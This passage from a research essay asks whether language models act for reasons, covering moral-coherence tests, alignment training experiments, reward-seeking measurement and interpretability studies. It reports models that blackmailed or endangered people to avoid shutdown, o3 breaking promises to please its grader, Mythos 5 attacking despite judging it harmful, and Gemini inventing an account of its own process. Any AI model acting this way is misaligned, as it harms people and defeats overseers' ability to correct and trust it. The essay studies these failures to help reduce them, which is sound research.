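| GLM 5.1 | 0.66 | 86 points | 7.5% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 77 points | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.61 | 75 points | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 97 points | 1.0% | Reasoning encrypted |

GPT-5.4 had the fewest failed defences and the least coherent decisions. This is possible because a defence takes place within one conversation, where the model only has to support a verdict already given. The coherence score compares decisions across separate conversations, and the model has no memory of the others. Similarly, a lawyer who chose sides by tossing a coin could defend each choice well, but the choices would not be coherent. The reverse is also possible, since a clerk can follow a simple rule consistently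 without being able to explain it.

The studies also differ in ways unrelated to this distinction. One used written dilemmas and the other simulated work, and the sampling temperature was 0.2 for the arguments and 0.7 for the decisions. Temperature can have a large effect, as in the insider trading test, where DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5 per cent of runs at temperature 0 and 53 per cent at 0.6.

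Each study provides evidence about a different part of choosing for reasons. A good defence shows that a model can connect considerations to a conclusion, one of the abilities Hills requires for understanding why. A coherent policy shows that relevant facts influence the decision and irrelevant ones don't. To choose for a reason, a system needs both, and the reason it gives must also be the one that led to its decision. Neither study tested that last requirement, and a model's explanation can be a good argument but still misstate what led to the decision.

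A tester could combine the two methods. The backup assistant would make its decision and say which facts it depended on and which were unimportant. In new conversations, the tester would then change those facts one at a time, using several wordings, and check whether the decision changed only when it should, given the assistant's own account. Consistent success would be much better evidence that the assistant's reasons guide its decisions than a high score in either study.

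### When judgement and conduct come apart

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to acting on universal principles. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages, whatever their size or design. Most people don't reason at those stages. Some models also gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose. The paper proposes testing models on pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer conflicts with the correct action. A model that had mainly learned to sound principled should choose the wrong action.

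The gap can also appear when a model is carrying out a task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in simulated replications of a July 2026 security incident. Their report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently carried out attacks even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

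Such a gap doesn't prove that the stated judgement was imitation. People also do things they sincerely believe are wrong, like a starving vegan who eats meat. In a model, the gap could arise because it learned to answer moral questions from the ethical writing in its training data, but learned to complete tasks by being rewarded for similar work. The model could then respond reliably in each setting without its judgement influencing its actions.

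Asking the backup assistant whether it would be wrong to delete a firm's only backup is therefore a poor test of what it will do. A tester has to give it a storage task and a working delete command, and leave it to notice on its own that deleting the backup might be wrong.

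## Training experiments: teaching actions compared with teaching reasons

Developers can learn more about which part of a model's training produced a good decision by changing the training, because someone who tests only the finished model usually has to guess. Suppose a developer trains two copies of the backup assistant on the same refusals to delete a firm's only backup, but explains to only one that the firm needs its records. Both copies will refuse in familiar cases. If the firm later stops needing some of the records, the copy that learned the reason should agree to delete them, while the other should keep refusing.

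A difference like this would show the effect of the reasons only if the training was otherwise the same. That is hard to arrange, because an explanation also adds words, facts, a moral tone and some idea of what kind of assistant would give it.

### Good conduct with and without ethical reasoning

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to remove this behaviour from Claude. The researchers used "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

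The researchers first generated many similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. This reduced misconduct only to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training on the best version reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent.

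In another dataset, users described their own dilemmas and the assistant advised them, so the assistant itself faced no temptation. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that nearly copied the test.

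| Further training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Honeypots, with more ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

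The advice result is hard to explain by the model recognizing a familiar test, because it was trained on advising other people and then tested on acting on its own with tools. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

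It is less clear that reasons caused the difference. The extra instructions told the assistant to follow rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the transcripts taught deference as well as reasoning. The original transcripts also contained some reasons. In one, the assistant declines to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity.

In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Leaving out this step raised misconduct from about 1 to 19 per cent, whereas leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised it only to 2 per cent. The quality of the responses evidently matters a great deal, but rewriting can improve the advice as well as the explanation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons either.

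Kutasov and colleagues also improved the model's conduct without adding reasons. They took ordinary safety training, in which users make harmful requests, and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Performance on the honeypots then improved faster. Variety alone can therefore produce some of the generalisation that we might otherwise credit to understanding.

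### Two values from the same cheeses

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came closer to changing only the reasons. A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave, and midtraining is a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. They wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one based the preferences on affordability and the other on a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

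The copy with the affordability spec preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other copy expressed more pro-American views on economic and cultural questions. Both copies were trained on extra documents, so extra text alone can't explain why they generalised in different directions. Copies given the documents but not the cheese training generalised less well, so the cheese training also contributed.

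Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. A model acting as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and it can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The midtraining documents explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means, and they drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Fine-tuning used only single exchanges with a user, without tools. Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the rate of misconduct from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on examples with reasoning traces, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 per cent respectively.

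These documents discussed self-preservation, which the test tempts a model to pursue, so some of the improvement may have come from covering that topic. Another experiment helps separate the two possibilities. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second in length.

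Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct, so a model can generalise better without learning why its rules exist. Explanations did more to prevent models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. For example, an assistant told to protect a firm's data might cite that rule to justify copying the data to its own server. In Qwen2.5, this kind of reasoning fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations and 12 per cent with subrules. In Qwen3, it fell from 6 per cent to 0 with explanations and 2 per cent with subrules. Explaining what a rule is for seems to make it harder to misuse, though the difference between explanations and subrules was small in Qwen3.

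The advantage of midtraining can also disappear with enough fine-tuning data. When fine-tuning examples were few, midtraining let Qwen2.5 reach the same level of misconduct with about 40 times fewer examples. But for Qwen3 models trained on reasoning traces, misconduct approached zero with or without midtraining as the number of examples rose towards 80,000. The reasoning traces also contained reasons, so this result doesn't show that training on actions alone is enough. And with misconduct near zero in both groups, the test can't reveal any difference that remains between them.

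### Reciting a principle and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model trained on documents about its constitution might memorise the text without internalising it, like the models that could define a rhyme scheme but not follow one. To check, they compared models trained on different sets of documents. They concluded that the models had "somewhat" internalised the constitution, because those that remembered it better also answered open questions about their values better and blackmailed less.

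The correlation is limited evidence that better recall improves conduct. The sets differed in size, and a model trained on more documents might improve on all three measures even if recall had no effect on conduct. Reinforcement learning also improved the models' recall of the constitution without improving the values expressed in their answers to the open questions.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes the same gap in Gemini 3 Flash, which was trained on documents about traits it was supposed to have. Early versions could name the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions behaved better on most tests of unfamiliar situations, especially after fine-tuning on sample conversations.

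The effects of training on documents may also be fragile. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a small model trained on documents about compassion for animals scored 77 per cent on a test of moral reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for an instruction-tuned model. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the training they chose also rewarded harmless behaviour. A better test of how firmly a model holds a principle would use later training unrelated to that principle.

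### When training favours pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning can also give a model a reason for acting that its developers never intended. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking (earning high reward through unintended actions) from reward-seeking (working out what would earn high reward and acting accordingly). A program that steers a boat in circles because this scores points is reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, since it has no concept of reward. A coding model that could rig its tests but refrains only because a grader might notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, so it does what its developers want but for the wrong reason.

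A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and memos saying that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while its leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party preferred, so the copies had no model behaviour to imitate.

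Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete their coding task only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues repeated this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that built up the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
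|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For other choices, they measured the influence of the grader as a difference in log-odds, which keeps rates near 0 or 100 per cent comparable with rates in the middle. On that scale, the late version's gap is

ln(0.87/0.13) − ln(0.09/0.91) ≈ 4.2

and the early version's is about 0.75. The pattern also appeared in a test of falsifying reports, and in trivial matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and European law changed little.

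The experiment resembles devaluing a rat's food. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed would earn approval, and its behavior changed without any new reward or penalty for breaking promises. A learner with only a Q-learning table would have kept behaving as before. The late version therefore gives better evidence of goal-directed choice than the early one, but the goal seems to be the grader's approval. In one run, the model recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and broke its promise.

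This evidence comes from a single training run, and reading the documents may have changed the models in other ways. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users still slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean that the documents failed.

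Training on varied tasks may favour reward-seeking, because working out what the grader will check can help in every task, whereas a habit such as checking for empty files earns reward only in tasks where files might be empty. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity lets such reasoning dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

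This complicates the finding that variety improved Claude's conduct. Varied training should favour any strategy that works across many situations, including both real concern for people and skill at guessing what graders want. Kutasov and colleagues mostly trained on examples rather than rewards, so pleasing a grader is a less likely explanation of their main results. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward-hack if its training encouraged it.

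### From better generalisation to a grasp of reasons

The right answer in every honeypot is to refrain, so a model that had merely become more cautious or more deferential would score as well as one that understood why blackmail is wrong. Google DeepMind found that a model can easily learn an action without learning when to use it. After the team trained Gemini on examples in which it sensibly asked for clarification of vague questions, it began asking for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?"

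A test can show that a model has grasped a reason only if it includes cases where the reason supports the opposite action. The cheese experiment could easily add one by making Brie cheaper than cream cheese. A model that preferred cream cheese because it was affordable should then switch to Brie, while the model with the American spec should not. Preferring cheap art and cheap transport shows that a value has spread to new subjects, whereas switching to Brie would show that the value controls the original preference, which is closer to what Woodward's "what if?" questions test.

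The experiment with the backup assistant needs the same kind of control. A developer could train three copies of the assistant on identical refusals, one with the true reason, one with an equally long and earnest explanation that doesn't justify refusing, and one with no explanation. If the copy with the irrelevant explanation improved as much as the copy with the true reason, the moral tone would explain the improvement. If only the copy with the true reason both refused to discard the decryption key and agreed to erase records the firm no longer needed, it would have learned a connection between the reason and the action. On an ability-based account, that connection is a large part of understanding why.

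### Choosing a character instead of learning a reason

Marks and colleagues' account of characters offers a rival explanation for all these improvements. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary of that account, describes human-like behaviour as the default for an AI assistant rather than something developers have to instil. If pre-training gives a model a repertoire of characters, documents full of good reasons may improve its behaviour by indicating which character it should play.

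The cheese results fit this explanation well. Suppose that, after reading the affordability documents, a model gives a 30 per cent chance that its character values affordability, 2 per cent that it favours American things and 68 per cent that it does neither. Suppose also that a character with either value would give each of the trained cheese answers 90 per cent of the time, and a character with neither would do so half the time. After ten such answers, Bayes' theorem gives affordability a weight of

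0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ / (0.3 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.02 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.68 × 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.93

The cheese answers make the character's values much clearer, but affordability remains 15 times as likely as a liking for American things. This would explain why the same conversations led to different values, and why documents and conversations worked better together. The calculation doesn't require the model to understand why affordability is a good reason to prefer anything.

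Kutasov and colleagues explain the original misconduct similarly. They think Claude treated the honeypot as the opening of a dramatic story and did what science fiction had led it to expect of an AI. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. Fictional stories about admirable AI systems also reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations.

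The effect of the name is good evidence that the model was playing a part, but poor evidence about what it understood. A name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so the model seems to fail the kind of test that changes an irrelevant detail, such as Monday to Tuesday. But a novelist who understands why sabotage is wrong can still write a saboteur. Shanahan and colleagues, who hold that there is nothing beneath a model's role-play, would say that its good behaviour is role-play too, because the honest assistant is another part it plays.

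A model may learn reasons even if training works by selecting a character. After training on advice, a model facing the blackmail scenario also considered telling the company's leaders about the engineer's affair. It rejected this too, reasoning that the affair had nothing to do with the decision to shut the model down. A stock refusal to commit blackmail would not have ruled out that option.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Model spec midtraining* raised another possibility, that a model that already knows it is an AI in training might read documents about its values and decide to pretend to hold them for now. One of the researchers replied that midtraining normally comes before a model has learned that it is an assistant, so it has no separate identity from which to pretend. But the email-agent experiments were an exception, because the researchers wanted to test whether the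 method worked on finished models. The large falls in misconduct therefore come from models that already had an identity as an assistant, although the results don't show that they were pretending.

Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", a sign that training on values can leave a gap between the model and its character. The difference persisted after training on examples of good answers, and even in Claude Opus 4.5.

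## Evidence from inside the network

A model that has learned why a backup matters and a model that has learned many separate habits might behave identically in every case a tester thinks of, but their internal calculations would differ. Researchers can examine those calculations because they have access to every number in the network, but they lack an account of what the numbers do. Keller and Eisenmann explain this gap with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for understanding any system that processes information: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the hardware that runs the procedure. Developers choose a language model's training objective and know its hardware, but the procedure comes from training and nobody writes it down, so interpretability research tries to recover it.

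### Reading a network and changing it

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of 500 numbers specifies a point in a space with 500 dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. Many researchers think that networks represent things as directions in this space, called features. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and reaches its highest values only when the input involves the bridge.

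A layer usually represents more features than it has neurons, so features overlap and a single neuron contributes to many of them. To separate them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the layer's activations from only a few features at a time. Researchers still disagree about how reliably this finds the features the model uses.

A probe tests for one piece of information. Researchers record the activations for many inputs, label each input by whether it has some property, and train a classifier to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe calculates w · x + b, where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. It predicts that the input has the property if the result is above zero.

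A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but Freire and colleagues point out that the network may not use it. Similarly, a phone's temperature can reveal that someone is playing a game on it, even though the game does not use the temperature.

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to intervene. They can remove part of a calculation (ablation) or strengthen or weaken a feature (steering). Concept injection, a method for testing self-reports, also adds something to the activations. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but researchers can learn little about its ordinary role from such an extreme setting. An intervention is more informative if both the change and the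 predicted result are precise.

Language models also have features for refusing in general, and suppressing one might make the backup assistant delete the folder whatever it believed about copies. A better experiment would leave the user's request unchanged and replace the network's representation of "only copy" with one of "tested second copy". The assistant should then delete the folder but still refuse to send the firm's invoices to a stranger. Unlike a behavioural test, this would change the assistant's belief directly.

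Researchers also look for circuits, groups of components that carry out a calculation together. One of the simplest, the induction head, completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text, one component marks "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, a later component finds the mark and makes "Jordan" more likely. The circuit works equally well on random tokens, so its procedure is general, but it only copies. Finding a general circuit is therefore not enough to show understanding.

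### A board that the network never saw

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing a disc on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. Trapped discs change colour. The training data was 20 million random games, given only as lists of moves such as E3 or D6, without the board or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left out every training game that began with it, the rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

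They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network serves as a control. Its weights are random, but probes still get about three-quarters of the squares right because its activations contain some information about the moves. Only accuracy above this figure is evidence that training produced a representation of the board.

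To test whether the network used that representation, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, such as from white to black. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The network averaged 2.68 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the legal moves on an impossible board, so it must have computed them from its representation.

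Beckmann and Queloz consider the objection that the non-linear probe, rather than the network, did much of the computation needed to identify the state of the board. A sophisticated classifier could find the jet stream in a climate model's calculations even if the model had no variable for it, but that wouldn't show that the model understood jet streams. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) weakened this objection by labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. With these labels, a linear probe could read the board accurately from the network's activations, and adding a vector to those activations was enough to change the network's predictions. The labels suit the game because the same rule for legal moves then applies to whoever is playing next.

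The interventions are the strongest answer to the objection because they show how the network uses the information. Other evidence is less decisive. Beckmann and Queloz found that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares lie close together and form a rough map of the board, but they acknowledge that a fainter map appears even without a trained network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board features in seven language models. But Freire and colleagues warn that networks can have similar internal geometry while responding to different properties of the input.

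The network also seems to rely less on the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. It learned to predict random legal moves, so its success is not evidence either way about whether it values any outcome, such as winning.

### From memorised sums to a method

The Othello network represents the facts of a position. A network that has to generalise from facts may also learn a method that connects them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12.

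The main network used modulus 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It trained on 30 per cent of the pairs and soon got all of those right, but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add by rotation. With modulus 5, each number is a fifth of a turn, or 72°, further round a circle than the last. Adding 3 and 4 means turning 216° and then another 288°. The total of 504° is a full turn plus 144°, which is two steps, so the answer is 2. The method needs no separate rule for wrapping around, because a full turn leads back to the start.

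The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles x and y with the standard formulas:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

It then scores every candidate answer c. With modulus 5, the score is cos(72° × (a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. But with modulus 113, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as high. The network therefore also does the calculation with larger steps and adds the scores. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, two step sizes are enough to give all the wrong answers the same low score.

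| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with steps of 72° | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Score with steps of 144° | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The network with modulus 113 used five step sizes. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2. Removing any of the five from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them, which shows that the network was using the rotations.

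### A jump in behaviour without a jump inside

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could track how it developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network mainly memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it still did badly on new pairs, but removing the rotations increasingly harmed its answers to memorised pairs, so it was coming to depend on the rotations. After that, it lost its memorised answers and its performance on new pairs jumped.

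Training penalised large weights, and the rotation method needs less weight than a long list of memorised answers. Without this penalty or something similar, the jump did not happen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers act as noise that hides the general method until that method is strong enough to compete.

Testing the network just before the jump would have suggested that it had only memorised answers, although the general method was already in place. Grokking is therefore a sudden change in behaviour caused by gradual change inside the network, like the replaying rat that suddenly stops pressing the lever. Memorising and calculating are still different in kind, because a list of about 3,800 answers cannot supply the other 8,900, but no single training pass turned one into the other. The jump isn't inevitable, since with enough training data the network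 improved on old and new pairs together.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the finished network meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it unites many facts under one principle and applies that principle to new cases. This seems too generous. The network cannot answer a simple "what if?" question, such as what the sum would be if numbers wrapped around at 12, because nobody can give it a different modulus. Like EQUATION, which has a fixed value of g, the network has a principle built in but no grasp of what would change if the constant in that principle were different.

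Different methods can also produce the same behaviour. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the same sums.

Researchers can easily miss a method that a network uses. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a tidy method in networks trained on modular multiplication, where researchers had seen what looked like a tangle of every possible frequency. It traces the tangle to their choice of mathematical tool. The paper instead analysed the network using discrete logarithms, which turn modular multiplication into addition, much as ordinary logarithms do for ordinary multiplication. The Othello board was similarly hard to read until researchers looked for "mine" and "yours". On a model-based account, a failed search is good evidence against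 understanding only if researchers were looking for the kind of structure that the network uses.

### Several methods at once

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these into three tiers of understanding. The last column of the table applies each tier to the backup assistant.

| Tier | What the network has | Example | What the backup assistant would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature that unites many appearances of a thing | The Golden Gate Bridge | A feature for "only copy" that responds both to a user's statement and to a list of files |
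| State of the world | Links between features, which it can update as things change | The Othello board | A record of the existing copies that changes when someone deletes one |
| Principled | A compact circuit that produces many facts | Addition by rotation | A general way to work out what any deletion would destroy |

A model can reach the highest tier in one task and rely on memorised text in another. It can also use several methods for the same task. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer at around 92, others work out its final digits, and together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms.

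These mechanisms can work against one another. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but models are still less likely to accept a valid syllogism if its premises are absurd, because mechanisms that respond to the content interfere with the circuit. In another experiment, researchers removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically. General methods and memorised material therefore seem to be at least partly separate inside a model.

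The four explanations of the backup assistant's refusal could therefore all be true. One mechanism might respond to familiar warnings about backups, another to the word "delete", and a third to the predicted loss of the records. If researchers suppressed the representation of the only copy and the assistant still refused, that representation might nonetheless have influenced the original refusal, because the habits could be strong enough to produce a refusal without it. To measure its influence, researchers would have to suppress the habits too, or use a case in which habit and foresight favour different actions.

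People also mix careful reasoning with shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a lot. But much of the detailed evidence they discuss concerns how a network produces a single token or a short answer, so it applies less to a model that can check and reject a quick answer in a long reasoning trace. They also report that models have trouble discovering new principles after training, but AI's mathematical proofs of late 2026 show that this is no longer a general limit.

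### Agents that must contain a world model

In the Othello and addition experiments, researchers looked for a structure and found it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead proved that any agent with sufficiently general abilities must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Let P be the probability that a particular action in one state leads to a particular next state. The theorem assumes that:

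- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can reach any state from any other
- the probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the current state
- the agent chooses its actions without randomness
- for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance

The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P, written P̂, whose error has a limit:

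|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if P = 0.5 and the agent does as well as possible (δ = 0) on goals with up to 51 steps, the estimate is off by at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its world model must be.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a robot must try a sticking door ten times. It can press a red button and succeed if the door opens at most k times, or press a blue button and succeed if the door opens more than k times. A competent robot picks the more likely result. If it presses blue when k = 6 and red when k = 7, the door probably opens about 70 per cent of the time. An observer can reconstruct the environment by offering many such choices, without looking inside the robot.

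The theorem depends on the agent's generality. A rat that only ever works for one food can manage with a table of stored values, but an agent that can pursue almost any goal needs information about where its actions lead. The theorem does not cover agents that handle only goals for the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. For random agents, δ must be below ½.

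Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. The theorem applies however the agent works, so it would cover an enormous table, like Blockhead's, that listed a good action for every goal and situation. An observer could calculate from the listed actions how likely the door is to stick, although no separate part of the table would represent that probability.

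The theorem also does not require an agent to understand why things happen. An agent can achieve its goals without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. If an action makes a disk hot and slow at the same moment, the agent needs to predict both changes but does not need to know whether the heat slows the disk.

The theorem also doesn't imply reflection, because the goals come from outside and an agent could meet every condition without being able to assess or revise any of them. It is unclear how far the theorem applies to the backup assistant. Richens and colleagues tested it in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where they could recover an accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. A firm's storage has far more states, and its staff keep changing it.

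### Is the right structure enough?

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a world model is not enough for human-level understanding. Their example, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a particular domino never falls. A world model that tracked every domino could predict this and trace it to the neighbouring dominoes, which never fell either. But the real explanation is that 641 is prime, and a list of which dominoes stood or fell does not include that fact.

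They make a similar point about proofs. Many mathematicians can verify each step of Don Zagier's one-sentence proof about sums of two squares but struggle to see why anyone would take them. A system that tracked only whether each step followed from the last would have the same trouble.

A defender could add "641 is prime" to the world model. Gupta and Pruthi reply that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders could explain away any failure by adding the missing concept. This objection would be fair if researchers could add concepts as they pleased, but they have to find them in the network. Nanda and colleagues might have found only a list of memorised sums, but they found rotations, and showed by removing them that the network relied on them. Researchers could likewise search a network trained on the domino computer for a representation of primality, change it, and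 check whether the network's predictions for new numbers changed correctly.

The objection therefore shows that an accurate world model is not always enough for understanding. It does not settle whether a network that uses the right abstractions understands, and Gupta and Pruthi do not deny that AI systems could understand. Chen and colleagues ask whether requiring a world model to affect behaviour adds an ability-based condition to a model-based account. It does, but the account needs that condition to exclude structure that a system never uses.

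*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues against looking for understanding in internal representations at all. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, it argues that representations get their meaning from a practice of giving and assessing reasons, so a richer world model would not bring a system closer to meaning. Beckmann and Queloz describe a possible reply, which is that training gives features functions, and these functions set a standard of correctness. If training shaped the bridge feature to track the bridge, the feature is in error when it leads Claude to describe itself as the bridge.

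This means features can be wrong, but Brandom's practice also requires speakers who answer for what they say. Language models do answer objections, and they defended their moral verdicts well when questioned. Whether that counts as taking part in the practice depends partly on what happens inside them. If changing the assistant's representation of the only copy altered both its decision and the reason it gave, the reason would at least be connected to the decision. If the change altered only the decision, the assistant would be defending its choice with a reason that had not produced it.

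## Self-report experiments: can a model detect its own internal states?

If researchers ask the backup assistant what led it to keep the folder and it answers "I chose to keep it", that is weak evidence by itself, because human writing is full of people describing their own choices. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was mimicking human accounts of writing. They add that a model that can mimic introspection might also be capable of real introspection, so researchers need a test that separates the two.

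### Four criteria for introspection

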